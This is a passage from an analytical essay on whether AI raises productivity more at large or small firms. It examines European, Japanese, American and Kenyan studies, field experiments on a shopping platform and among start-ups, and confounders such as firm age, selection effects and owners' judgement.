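The S&P 500 also contains the companies that sell AI. When Nvidia sells more chips or Microsoft rents out more computing power, the index's revenue per worker rises even if no employee at either company uses AI. Fortune quotes Slok as seeing "no signs of AI in profit margins or earnings expectations" outside the Magnificent Seven. TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026) reports that Slok wrote in October that AI had so far brought no financial payoff to American companies outside technology. If Slok is right, the difference Kwon found has little to do with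 company size and mostly separates companies that sell AI from those that mostly don't.

Changes in an index's membership can also distort the comparison. Companies that grow fast enough leave the Russell 2000 for an index of larger companies, and struggling large companies move down into it. Unless the calculation follows the same companies throughout, the small group keeps losing its best performers, just as the statistics on nonemployers lose a translator who hires an employee.

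AI probably explains little of the gap, judging by the financial executives' estimates. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, AI raised implied productivity in 2025 by about half a point more at large firms than at small ones. Three years at that pace would produce a gap of about 1.5 points, compared with Kwon's 17.8. The earlier years probably contributed less, since fewer firms used AI then.

Kwon's comparison would be weak evidence about small firms even if it isolated the effect of AI. The Russell 2000 includes no one-person businesses, and many of its companies have thousands of employees, which would make them large firms in the survey of financial executives and under every European definition.

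*What comes after the bubble could be electrifying* (Ro, 2026) quotes Kwon as saying that "the next leg of AI adoption is in small caps", meaning companies with a low stock-market value. Wells Fargo estimates that saving 1% of labour costs would raise earnings per share by about 2% in the S&P 500 and more than 6% in the small-cap Russell 2000.

That estimate reflects thinner profits at small companies and does not mean that AI works better there. Suppose a large company pays $200 million in wages and makes a profit of $100 million. Saving 1% of wages adds $2 million, or 2%, to its profit. For a smaller company that pays $60 million and makes $10 million, the same 1% saving is only $600,000, but it adds 6% to profit. If wages rose by 1% instead, profit would fall by 6% at the smaller company and 2% at the large one.

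## Whether measured gains rise with firm size

In a study of more than 12,000 firms, AI raised labour productivity by about 4% at the European firms that used it, and medium-sized and large firms gained significantly more than small ones. In experiments on an online shopping platform, the estimated gains were often larger for smaller sellers, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Neither result relies on owners' or executives' own estimates of how much AI helped. However, the studies cover different kinds of AI, and only the platform's sellers had it set up for them.

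### American firms as a stand-in for European ones

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, matched the European Investment Bank's yearly survey of firms in the EU and the United States with company accounts. To deal with selection, the researchers used an instrumental variable, namely how common AI was among similar American firms. They proceeded in four steps:

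1. For each European firm, they found American firms in the same sector and of similar size, with similar investment, innovation, financing and management.
2. They gave the European firm a score equal to the share of those American firms that used AI.
3. They used the scores to predict which European firms would adopt AI.
4. They checked whether firms with a higher predicted chance of adoption were more productive, after adjusting for country, sector, year and finances.

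Some invented figures show how this produces a gain per adopter. Suppose 60% of the American counterparts of one group of European firms use AI, compared with 20% for a second group. In Europe, 45% of the first group and 25% of the second adopt it, and the first group is 0.8% more productive. If AI explains the whole difference, 20 percentage points of extra adoption produced 0.8% of extra productivity:

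gain per adopter = 0.8% ÷ 0.20 = 4%

The American adoption rate helps because a good year, an energetic manager or a regional subsidy at a German firm cannot have led American firms to adopt AI. The researchers argue that American adoption is "plausibly independent of EU-specific factors", in a column quoted in Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*.

A Slashdot reader objected that American adoption need not predict European adoption. The third step addresses this, since the method would fail if American rates did not predict European ones. A harder problem is that the European firms with AI-heavy American counterparts are themselves the innovative and well-managed ones, because the researchers matched firms on those traits. Such firms might be more productive even without AI, so the 4% is right only if the adjustments remove that advantage. A worldwide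 boom in one industry could also raise both American AI use and European productivity.

The American sample is small too. According to heise online's *Economically significant*, the researchers compared the European firms with 800 American ones. Dividing these among four sectors and four size classes would leave an average of only 50 per group, before any matching on innovation or management.

### What a 4% gain means

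The 4% is a difference in the level of productivity, not an annual growth rate. A firm that would have produced €80,000 per worker without AI produces €83,200 with it. That gain is useful to an owner but far smaller than the savings many people report on single tasks.

Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning each worker has more equipment and software. If capital's share of income is 0.3, each worker would need about 13% more capital to produce 4% more. That capital costs money, so the firm's profit may not rise in proportion to its output. Workers at firms with AI also earned higher wages, so they received part of the gain.

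The researchers infer capital deepening because AI did not reduce employment. This rules out a gain that comes only from cutting jobs, the kind some executives at large American firms expect. But a firm could also produce more with the same staff and equipment, which would raise total factor productivity instead.

### Which European firms gained

In the European data, large firms that used AI gained more from it than small firms that did. AI use was also more common among large firms, at 45% of those with more than 250 employees compared with 24% of those with 10 to 49. Even if adopters of both sizes had gained 4%, the average gain across all firms, including those that didn't use AI, would have been 1.8% for large firms and about 1% for small ones. A larger gain per adopter at large firms widens that gap.

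heise online reports that small firms often lack the resources and expertise to use AI to the necessary extent. This fits the fixed-cost model. In the summary of *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, the researchers add that investment in software, data and training supports the gains.

How much such investment adds is less clear, because press accounts of the study disagree about the units. Slashdot reports that an extra percentage point of spending on training amplifies AI's effect by 5.9%, and an extra point on software and data by 2.4%. Gizchina's *AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe* (2026) gives the training figure as 5.9 percentage points in one place and as 5.9 times in another. Starting from a 4% gain, an extra point of training would produce very different results:

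| Meaning of the 5.9 figure | AI's effect with one extra point of training |
|---|---|
| 5.9% larger | 4.2% |
| 5.9 percentage points larger | 9.9% |
| 5.9 times as large | 23.6% |

The first is the easiest to believe. Under the second, a firm that put five more percentage points of its spending into training would raise its productivity by almost another 30%. If both figures are in the same unit, an extra point spent on training adds about two and a half times as much to productivity as one spent on software and data.

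The survey's design limits what a small-business owner can learn from the European result. Its question covers "big data analytics and AI", so a retailer that has analysed millions of loyalty-card records for years can answer yes without using a chatbot. Large firms have far more data of this kind. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in firms, notes that the study covers 2019 to 2024 and does not distinguish generative AI from other kinds, or firms that develop AI from those that buy it. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so much of the measured gain may come from older technology.

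The survey also leaves out the smallest businesses, such as a translator who works alone. According to Ipsos' *EIB Investment Survey 2025*, it covers firms outside the financial sector with at least five employees.

### Other comparisons by size

A Japanese study does include very small firms, and its estimates rise at every step. *AI Investment and Firm Productivity* (2025) also uses instrumental variables, and it gives these figures:

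| Employees | Estimated productivity gain | Average AI investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.8% | ¥23.4 million |
| 11–50 | 1.5% | ¥47.8 million |
| 51–250 | 2.3% | ¥95.2 million |
| 250 or more | 4.2% | ¥187.4 million |

The investment column is a reason for caution. A firm with at most ten employees that spends ¥23.4 million (well over $100,000) spends at least ¥2.3 million per worker, while a firm with 250 or more employees spends at most ¥750,000 per worker. So the smallest firms paid at least three times as much per worker for a fifth of the gain. Fixed costs could explain this, but a business that small with a six-figure AI budget has little in common with one that pays for a $20 subscription.

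The estimates for small firms may also be unreliable. Economists usually look for an F-statistic of at least 10 to show that an instrument predicts AI investment well enough. The study reports 8.2 for the smallest size class and 6.1 for the next smallest. If these figures refer to that test, the instrument is weak for both classes.

*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) estimates that each additional AI device a company brings out is associated with 2.9% higher labour productivity at small firms and 4.2% at large ones. The estimate for large firms is higher but less certain. It is based on only 109 companies, compared with 355 small ones, and it loses statistical significance under one of the study's methods, while the estimate for small firms holds under all of them. The study also looks at companies selling AI as part of a product, not at the use of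 AI for tasks such as writing invoices.

Large size alone does not seem to guarantee a gain. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares revenue per employee among America's largest listed companies from 2016 to 2025. Companies that had adopted AI more extensively did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. The gains may not have appeared yet, or, outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff may have been more eager to try AI. If so, AI could be helping those companies even though they still have lower revenue per employee than their peers.

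### Seven experiments on a shopping platform

Randomised experiments avoid much of this guesswork. Fang and colleagues studied seven between September 2023 and June 2024 on a large platform where manufacturers, mostly small businesses, sell to shoppers in more than 100 countries. Two of the researchers consulted for the platform and a third worked there.

The platform added generative AI to seven parts of its business. In six experiments, it randomly chose which shoppers would get the AI version, and in the seventh it randomly chose products. Prices and everything else stayed the same. The researchers had detailed sales data for five experiments:

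| What AI did | What it replaced or supplemented | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Answered shoppers' questions before a purchase | a message that no service was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreted and translated searches | basic translation | +2.9% |
| Wrote product descriptions | human descriptions, or none | +2.1% |
| Wrote marketing messages for phones | messages by staff | +1.6%, not significant |
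| Rewrote product titles for Google ads | sellers' own titles | −4.5%, not significant |

The platform's own analysts evaluated the other two. AI raised the success rate in disputes over refunded card payments by 15%, and live translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%. The analysts did not report whether these results were statistically significant.

AI increased sales mainly by getting more people to buy, since those who bought spent about as much as before. They did not return more of what they bought, and returns fell where AI had written the descriptions or marketing messages. This is some evidence that AI wasn't leading people into purchases they regretted.

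The 16.3% gain is measured against no service, which is the usual situation for a small seller with nobody available to answer questions in twenty languages. Where human agents were already answering questions, the chatbot alone gave service of about the same quality. When the chatbot could pass difficult questions to a person, sales were 25% higher than with no service and 11.5% higher than with human agents alone, though the 11.5% difference is only weakly significant.

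These figures support both sides of the debate. AI was most valuable where nobody had been doing the work, which fits the case for small firms. But only a business with staff to take over the difficult questions could get the 25%, and a sole trader who is asleep when a shopper in Brazil writes gets only the 16.3%.

Fang and colleagues think the model failed at writing advertising titles because the platform had not trained it for advertising, so it left out words that shoppers search for. A small seller who pastes a title into a general chatbot might make the same mistake and never notice without an experiment.

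### Large and small sellers

Fang and colleagues could compare sellers in only three of the seven experiments, those on searches, marketing messages and advertising titles. The chatbot and product description experiments used the platform's own goods. The most encouraging results for small sellers, including the 6.5% gain for products with little or no description, therefore come from a very large company's stock.

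The study used three separate measures to divide small sellers from large ones. A seller counted as small if it was among the lower-selling shops that together made half of all sales, had been on the platform for less than five years, or had fewer than three user accounts. The last measure is especially useful because shops with one or two accounts are typically run by one person or a family, and few other studies of AI and sales come so close to measuring people who work alone.

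The estimated gains were often larger for the smaller and newer sellers, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is unsurprising, because even the overall effects were uncertain. For searches, the 95% confidence interval around the 2.9% gain runs from about 0.1% to 5.7%, even with 1.8 million shoppers. Splitting the sales between two groups of sellers makes each estimate even less certain. Either group could have gained twice as much as the other without the experiment detecting the difference.

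In the same experiments, shoppers who had bought little on the platform before responded more strongly to AI than regular customers did, a statistically significant difference. So the experiments could detect a large enough difference between groups, but the differences between sellers were either too small or too noisy to detect.

Higher sales do not necessarily mean higher productivity. A seller whose sales rise by 3% has 3% more parcels to pack, and the researchers did not measure sellers' working hours. The experiments were also short, covering between one day and about two months. Most sellers' rivals did not yet have the same help, and a good description will not win customers from competing shops if they all have excellent ones.

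The experiments do show that a small business can benefit from advanced AI without paying to set it up. The platform's engineers built the tools, connected them to its records and tested them. By 2025 the platform had more than 60 such applications, many more than a family shop could build or even try out.

### Small gains in Ireland and no clear gain across the euro area

Most firms have no platform to do this for them, and their average gains may be smaller than the 4% estimate suggests. Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, used official data on Irish firms from 2013 to 2024. They matched firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, then tracked the difference in productivity. On average, the gains were small, delayed and short-lived.

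The J-curve can explain a late gain, but it explains a fading one less easily, because the benefits of better procedures should last. Competitors may have caught up, or many firms may have tried AI, found a modest use for it and moved on.

The gains depended considerably on what firms used AI for. They were larger, faster and longer-lasting at Irish firms that used it for marketing, business administration or computer security. The same was true of firms with AI that helps people make decisions or automates routine steps, such as copying details from an email into an invoice. Colajanni similarly found that, across Europe, process automation and image recognition had the strongest links with labour productivity, and that the gains were most visible in marketing and sales.

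Marketing and administration are also the jobs that owners of small firms most often do badly or late, so this is encouraging for them. But firms that choose a definite purpose for AI may be better managed than firms that buy it without one.

In the euro area as a whole, AI users are no more likely than other firms to report rising productivity. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, a European Central Bank study, used a survey of around 6,000 firms in 12 countries. They had no direct measure of productivity in the survey, so they worked out its direction from recent changes in turnover and staff:

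| | Fewer staff | Same staff | More staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher turnover | productivity rose | productivity rose | left out |
| Same turnover | productivity rose | left out | did not rise |
| Lower turnover | left out | did not rise | did not rise |

The researchers checked this measure against company accounts, and firms that it classed as productive did have higher value added per employee. But it is weak for comparing firms by size, because it leaves out every firm that is growing and hiring, and those may be the small firms that gain most from AI. It also treats a 1% rise in turnover the same as a doubling. A question about the last three months could easily miss a 4% gain spread over several years, so the result doesn't contradict the one from Aldasoro and colleagues.

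In the same survey, the difference in productivity gains between AI users and non-users was no longer statistically significant once Ferrando and colleagues adjusted for firm size, sector and country. Large firms were more likely than those with fewer than ten employees both to use AI (87% compared with 60%) and to become more productive (41% compared with 31%). Without the adjustment, AI users would therefore be more likely to show gains even if AI had no effect.

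Industry mattered more than firm size. In information technology and research, firms that used AI were more likely to report rising productivity than firms that did not, and occasional users were about as likely to report this as heavy users. Ferrando and colleagues think these firms already have the skills and data that AI needs. A three-person software business may therefore be better placed to gain from AI than a bus company with 500 drivers.

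Rising turnover may also partly reflect rising prices. Firms that make significant use of AI expect to raise their prices by about 0.85 percentage points more over the next year than non-users do. Those increases would raise turnover per worker even if the firms produced nothing extra.

### Sales gains that shrink as companies grow

In American data from 2007 to 2018, before ChatGPT, the sales gains from AI were smaller at the largest companies. Gozen, Gunes and Karaca (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, trade, and firm dynamics*, compared companies that employed AI specialists with similar companies that did not. Those with specialists had 18.6% higher sales, and the advantage lasted for at least five years. Companies of every size had this advantage, but it was smaller at those that were larger or already employed many specialists.

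Smaller companies gained mainly at home and larger ones mainly abroad. Exporters gained more than others, but the figures for the difference are inconsistent. In one place the effect is "25% larger" for exporters, which would make it about 23%, and in another exporters gain 26% on top of the general increase.

This encouraging result may not apply to unlisted small firms, because the companies come from Babina and colleagues' data on listed companies. Even the smaller companies have shares on a stock exchange and can recruit machine-learning experts. Gozen and colleagues also explicitly exclude easy-to-use tools such as ChatGPT from their definition of AI.

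A smaller percentage gain can be worth more money at a larger company. An 18.6% gain in sales is worth $18.6 million to a company with sales of $100 million, while a 2% gain is worth $1 billion to one with sales of $50 billion. Higher sales also don't necessarily mean higher productivity, since the companies that Babina and colleagues studied added staff almost as fast as sales.

The two studies' findings also seem to differ on size, since Babina and colleagues found a stronger link between AI and growth among large companies. They measured how growth changed as a company raised its share of AI specialists, whereas Gozen and colleagues compared companies with and without specialists. A first data scientist may make a large difference to a smaller company, while a large one has to hire many before the effect shows. Gozen and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary, so the difference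 may shrink with further research.

### Why the results differ

The three main comparisons by size differ in almost every respect:

| | Kind of AI | Years | Outcome | Who set it up | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | AI or big data analytics | 2019–2024 | labour productivity | mostly each firm | medium and large firms |
| Fang and colleagues | generative AI | 2023–2024 | sales | the platform | perhaps smaller sellers |
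| Gozen and colleagues | AI built by specialists | 2007–2018 | sales | each company | smaller listed companies, in percentage terms |

The most important difference between the European study and the platform experiments is probably who did the set-up. Large firms should gain more per worker when each firm has to prepare its own data and train its own staff. That advantage should disappear when a platform does this work for all its sellers, and the experiments found no clear sign of it. Both results fit the fixed-cost model, but they are not a test of it because the outcomes and the businesses also differ.

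Differences in the kind of AI studied could explain the contrast just as well. A company needs a lot of data to use older analytics tools but only a login to use a chatbot, so the older tools favour large firms more. If the European researchers repeated their work but asked only about generative AI, they might find a smaller gap between small and large firms, though the gap might remain if small firms use chatbots only for occasional small tasks.

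Some French research suggests that firms have gained less from buying AI than from developing it. Ferrando and colleagues cite a study in which only firms that developed AI themselves were significantly more productive. *From the firm- to the application-level* describes another, based on French data from 2019, in which firms that used AI had less steady productivity growth, and the effect was concentrated among those that bought it. Small firms nearly always buy their AI. But the AI a French firm could buy in 2019 was much less capable, and usually harder to install, than what a sole trader can now rent for $20 a month.

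## Whether a firm's age and its owner's skill matter more than its size

Small American businesses that paid for AI month after month grew faster than those that only tried it, but the gain was clear only at businesses less than eight years old. In Kenya, an AI adviser seems to have helped owners whose businesses were already doing well and harmed the others. These results support a third view, that size mostly stands in for other things, mainly how settled a firm's routines are and how well its owner can judge AI's suggestions.

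Researchers can easily mistake an effect of a firm's age for an effect of its size. McElheran and colleagues warn that the two are hard to separate because they tend to go together. Fang and colleagues studied sellers on a shopping platform, and one of the three measures of a "small" seller was its age, less than five years on the platform. Suppose AI raises productivity by 6% at young firms and 1% at old ones, whatever their size. If 60% of small firms are young but only 10% of large firms are, the average gain is 4% for small firms and 1.5% for large ones. Researchers who compared firms only by size would conclude that small firms gain more, although size made no difference.

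Differences in skill may instead favor large firms. Suppose AI adds 6% at firms whose leaders judge its advice well and takes away 2% at firms whose leaders judge it badly. If 80% of large firms and 40% of small ones have leaders who judge it well, large firms gain 4.4% on average and small ones 1.2%. Comparisons by size could then disagree just because they include different mixes of firms.

### Revenue at younger and older firms

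The largest study of age, the JPMorganChase Institute's *Scaling up* (3 December 2026), covers only small businesses. It uses payment records from about 124,000 of them to compare firms that began paying for AI consistently with firms that had tried AI but were not using it regularly. This is fairer than a comparison with firms that never tried AI, because the owners in both groups were curious enough to try it.

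In their first year, regular users took in about $47,000 more than the comparison group, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses using AI made $47,000 more in a year, JPMorganChase finds*. That is about 4% of the roughly $1.2 million that the average regular user had made in a year beforehand. The results for months 13 to 18 differed by age:

| Age of firm | Revenue compared with firms that only tried AI |
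|---|---|
| 3 years or less | +6.1% |
| 4–7 years | +7.3% |
| 8 years or more | no statistically significant gain |

The oldest group had no significant gain at any point in the 18 months.

A person who works alone should not expect $47,000. For a translator with revenue of $80,000, a gain of 4% is $3,200.

The headline of Lichtenberg's article, that older firms "got nothing", overstates the result, which was that they had no statistically significant gain. An estimated gain of 2%, with a margin of error of three points either way, would also not be significant. The youngest firms were not the furthest ahead, although one might expect them to be if routines become a little more fixed every year. The difference of 1.2 points could be chance.

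Chi Mac, who co-wrote the report, suggested to Lichtenberg that some older firms have "legacy processes" that make AI harder to integrate, or lack the staff to integrate it. Mac called this a hypothesis that fits the data, but the data can't be used to test it.

Another possibility is that owners of older firms have different goals. Someone who has run a plumbing business for 25 years may have all the customers they want and use AI to spend less time on paperwork, which leaves revenue unchanged.

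### Growth at the same margins

Regular users' expenses also rose in the first year, by about $31,000 more than the comparison group's. The JPMorganChase Institute describes margins as largely unchanged. For a business with $1.2 million in revenue and a 10% profit margin, an extra $47,000 of revenue and $31,000 of expenses would raise the margin only to 10.9%. These firms also spent a larger share of their card spending on software and digital marketing, so they seem to have used AI as part of an effort to grow.

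Whether these firms also became more productive depends on how many hours people worked, which payment records do not show. Suppose a firm of ten has revenue of $1.2 million, buys $500,000 of goods and services and works 20,000 hours a year. The same extra revenue and expenses could mean any of these:

| Where the extra $31,000 goes | Value added | Hours | Value added per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
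| Before AI | $700,000 | 20,000 | $35.00 | |
| Advertising, software and supplies | $716,000 | 20,000 | $35.80 | +2.3% |
| Wages for 1,000 extra hours | $747,000 | 21,000 | $35.57 | +1.6% |
| Advertising, software and supplies, while the owner works 500 more unpaid hours | $716,000 | 20,500 | $34.93 | −0.2% |

In the last case, the owner works about ten extra hours a week to serve the new customers, and output per hour falls slightly.

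Unchanged margins don't rule out a larger productivity gain, since customers or employees may receive the benefit. But some of the extra revenue may come from rivals. If AI helps one florist write better advertisements and win orders from the florist across the street, the first florist grows but small firms as a group do not.

### Firms that keep paying

A firm's success can affect whether it keeps paying for AI after trying it. An owner who is losing customers will look for subscriptions to cancel, while one with plenty of orders may not notice the charge.

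Suppose AI has no effect on revenue and 100 firms try it. Half would grow by 8% anyway, and the other half would not grow. If 40 of the growing firms keep paying but only 20 of the others do, the 60 regular users grow by 5.3% on average, while the 40 that stop grow by 2%. That 3.3-point gap is close to the 4% in the study, even though AI had no effect. Adjusting for earlier revenue would not remove the gap if the growth started only after the firms began paying.

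Selection could also produce the difference by age. Growth usually varies more among young firms than among old ones, so selection can create a larger gap among young firms. If the growing half of older firms grew by only 2%, the same pattern of cancellations would create a gap of 0.8 points, which a study could easily miss.

Some errors could instead make the gain from AI look too small. A firm that stops paying for AI may have switched to a free version or to AI inside its accounting software. If AI raises revenue, such firms raise the comparison group's revenue and reduce the measured gain. Still, the study cannot show how much of the 4% comes from AI, and its finding on age is no more reliable than its other findings.

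### What older firms can lose

There is better evidence from factories that age matters apart from size. McElheran and colleagues adjusted for size in all their comparisons of American manufacturers. The average factory in their main sample had about 170 employees and was 29 years old, and most of the factories belonged to companies with several sites. The early productivity losses from AI occurred mostly at older factories. At younger ones, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021.

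When older factories adopted AI, they often dropped structured management practices that seem to have worked, and this change can explain roughly half of their loss in total factor productivity. McElheran and colleagues describe one such practice from an earlier study of a car plant, where workers wrote production problems on a whiteboard and managers used the notes to fix faults for everyone who did a similar job. Such a system needs little technology, but it stores what workers have learned over many years.

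This explanation is more precise than "legacy processes" and leads to different advice. If old routines hold knowledge that AI lacks, an accountancy firm should keep its checklists and weekly reviews at least until it knows what the AI can replace, whereas it should get rid of them if they only slow AI down.

But these factories used older kinds of AI, and a chatbot disrupts an office much less than new machinery disrupts a production line. Start-ups with strategies aimed at growth also did particularly well, so young firms' advantage may come partly from their ambition rather than their age.

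A large, old company can also have young parts, such as a new factory or a team working on a new product without inherited procedures. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output clearly in code repositories created since 2022 but not in older ones. The age of the work may therefore matter more than the age of the company.

Older firms may also need longer than 18 months to benefit. Among manufacturers of all ages, greater AI use was associated with 0.8% higher employment growth over four years. A small firm with twenty years of procedures could still have been in the early dip of the J-curve when the bank's study ended.

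### The same adviser, opposite results

A firm's age cannot explain the results in Kenya, where nearly all the businesses were young. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of small businesses, including poultry farms, clothing shops and internet cafés. The median owner was 26 years old, had a degree and had been in business for one year. Nine in ten made a monthly profit of between about $15 and $340.

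In 2023, Otis and colleagues randomly gave 322 of the owners free use of a WhatsApp adviser built on GPT-4. It answered most questions with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 received business guides so that both groups would feel they were getting help. The researchers then surveyed the owners four times and combined their weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one performance index.

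They divided the owners into those above and below the median before the trial. The effects are in standard deviations of the index:

| Owners | Effect of the AI adviser | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| Stronger performers | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 |
| Weaker performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |

The effect on revenue or profit was a gain of about 15% for stronger performers and a loss of about 8% for weaker ones. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and describes the gain more cautiously, as one that stronger performers "may have" had. The loss is better established than the gain because the interval for stronger performers includes zero.

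Weaker and stronger performers asked similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions per owner on average, but they used it differently. When describing recent changes to their business, 39% of weaker performers without the AI adviser mentioned discounts or advertising. The share was almost 12 percentage points higher among those with the adviser. Stronger performers made changes that suited their situation, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

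Cutting prices can be ruinous even when it sounds sensible. A trader who buys a shirt for 800 shillings and sells it for 1,000 makes 200. A 10% price cut reduces that profit to 100, so the shop has to sell twice as many shirts to make the same total profit. An AI without information about the shop's costs may still recommend the discount, so the owner has to do this calculation.

Otis and colleagues conclude that stronger performers were better at choosing good suggestions over bad ones. The HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* draws the same lesson for companies in general. Columbia Business School quotes Otis's co-author David Holtz as saying, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access".

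This is plausible, but the trial did not measure judgement. It divided owners by revenue and profit, which also depend on money, location and luck. An owner with savings can buy gaming accessories and wait for customers, while one without savings may try a discount because it costs nothing up front. The explanation also came from exploratory analysis of what owners wrote, and it changed after an early draft, in which Otis and colleagues attributed weaker performers' results to the harder questions they asked.

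The result nevertheless suggests that being young and small is not enough for a firm to gain from AI. About 84% of the owners had no business older than two years, so there were few settled routines to get in the way, yet the weaker half still lost money using a free tool.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might prompt the owner for the cost of the shirts before suggesting a discount. Holtz thinks the AI adviser needs only "a few tweaks" to help most owners, and mentions evidence that human coaches can improve the results. The AI costs only a few dollars per owner, but adding a coach would make the help much more expensive.

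### Set tasks and open choices

Experiments with employees have mostly found the reverse of the Kenyan result. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which AI improved weaker consultants' work by 43% and stronger consultants' by 17%. In customer support, novices resolved 30–34% more problems per hour with AI, while the most experienced staff gained little.

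Cruces and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, studied the information provided and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than those with less. With AI, both groups did better, and the gap shrank to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size.

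The boss's email probably explains much of the contrast with Kenya, because it specified the problem and participants had everything they needed to solve it. A shopkeeper has to work out whether the problem is price, stock, location or staff before AI can help with it. The Argentine task also took only about 20 minutes and had a right answer that graders could recognise, whereas a bad decision about prices may take weeks to show in the accounts.

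Most employees of a large insurer work on tasks that someone else has chosen, and a colleague can check the result. AI may therefore narrow the gap between strong and weak claims handlers while widening the gap between strong and weak sole traders. The insurer needs only a few people with good judgement to decide where thousands of staff should use AI. A solo founder has to make those decisions alone, so skill matters more in a one-person business.

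It is less clear which skill matters. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had 179 university students spend three days learning how language models work, some with ChatGPT and others with ordinary sources. On average, students with ChatGPT did better on a test. Their gains depended on how well they could question the AI and check its answers, not on their grades or what they already knew. Students who were weak at this gained little or did worse.

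In Kenya, by contrast, owners who had used ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial gained no more than the others. Knowing how to use AI may be enough to learn a subject for a test, but knowledge of the business probably matters more when running a shop.

### Start-ups that learned where to use AI

Some of this knowledge can be taught. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) ran an experiment with 515 high-growth start-ups from around the world. All of them received access to advanced AI models, credits to pay for using them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice.

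The start-ups that saw the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other group, especially in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside capital was 39.5% lower, while their demand for labour was about the same.

Kim and colleagues use the term "mapping problem" for the difficulty of finding where AI is useful in a business. Most leaders begin with obvious uses, such as a customer service chatbot. One field services start-up in the trial went further and rebuilt dispatching, bookkeeping, scheduling and debt collection as connected AI tools. A young firm can do this more easily because it has no dispatch department to reorganise. But the start-ups in the other group, which were also young and had the same AI, found fewer uses for it.

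The gains were largest among the top tenth of start-ups, so the 1.9 figure does not mean that a typical start-up nearly doubled its revenue. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have ten start-ups, and nine in each group earn $1,000. The tenth earns $11,000 in the first group and $29,000 in the second. The totals are $20,000 and $38,000, so the second group has 1.9 times the revenue even though nine of its ten start-ups earn no more than those in the first. Starting revenue could also be very low, as with one real start-up that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

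Higher revenue without more demand for labour looks more like a productivity gain than the growth in the bank's study does. But founders can work longer hours instead of hiring, and many would do so for ten weeks. The trial also gave everyone AI, so it measures the value of knowing where to use AI rather than the gain from AI itself.

The start-up trial's results on skill differ from the Kenyan trial's. *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post about the start-up study, reports that the gains were no larger for founders with a technical background or for start-ups that were already doing well. The effect on winning customers was somewhat concentrated among start-ups that had none before. The results may differ because the Kenyan adviser left owners to pick from a mixed list of suggestions, whereas the case studies described changes that had already worked elsewhere. Good examples may partly make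 up for a lack of experience. Founders who join a programme for high-growth start-ups may also be more alike than shopkeepers who answer a Facebook advertisement.

Finding good examples of AI use also takes about as much work for a small firm as for a large one, so a large company can more easily take it on, but a trade association could do the work once for all its members. A use of AI that works for one plumber is also more likely to work for another plumber than for an insurer.

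### Where large firms would rank

The bank's study and both trials of young businesses leave out large enterprises, so they can show which small firms gain more than others, but not whether age matters more than size. Suppose AI raises revenue by 7% at young small firms and not at all at old ones. A large, old insurer might gain 3%, which is more than the old small firms but less than the young ones, or it might gain 10%, which is more than either. The studies would have produced the same results in both cases.

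The factory study comes closer to answering the question because it includes large companies and adjusts for size. It shows that age matters among factories of similar size, but not that age matters more than size. McElheran and colleagues also argue that if young and old firms suffered equally at first, AI's economies of scale would let established companies benefit sooner. Greater losses at older firms work against this advantage, and both effects could easily occur in the same company.

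Trials at large firms have used different measures. TechInformed describes a field experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms, in which active users of a generative AI tool spent two fewer hours a week on email. They also spent less time in the measured Microsoft applications outside normal hours. Without knowing what the workers did with the time they saved on email, we can't tell whether it is worth more or less than a 15% gain at a Kenyan internet café.

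## Whether one person with AI can do the work of a company

Thousands of one-person businesses now take in more than $1 million a year, and their number is growing fast. But the typical solo start-up earned less in its first six months in 2025 than in 2024, and the best founding teams still overtake the best solo founders within two years. AI has made it much easier to build a product alone, but it has done less to help founders find and keep customers.

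### The billion-dollar bet

In early 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he and other technology bosses had a betting pool on when the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear. According to Fortune (2024), Altman said such a company "would have been unimaginable without AI and now will happen". The website *Meaning in the Age of AI* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was 70–80% confident that it would happen around 2026. Amodei thought the most likely fields were proprietary trading, tools for software developers and automated customer service.

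In Fortune (2026), Kuo Zhang of Alibaba.com, a wholesale marketplace, argues that a growing company once had to build a department for each problem, such as French VAT or suppliers in Shenzhen, and that software now does this work. OpenAI, which like Alibaba.com sells to the founders it describes, makes the more modest claim that AI can supply some of the skills that founders without business partners or money to hire help would otherwise have to learn.

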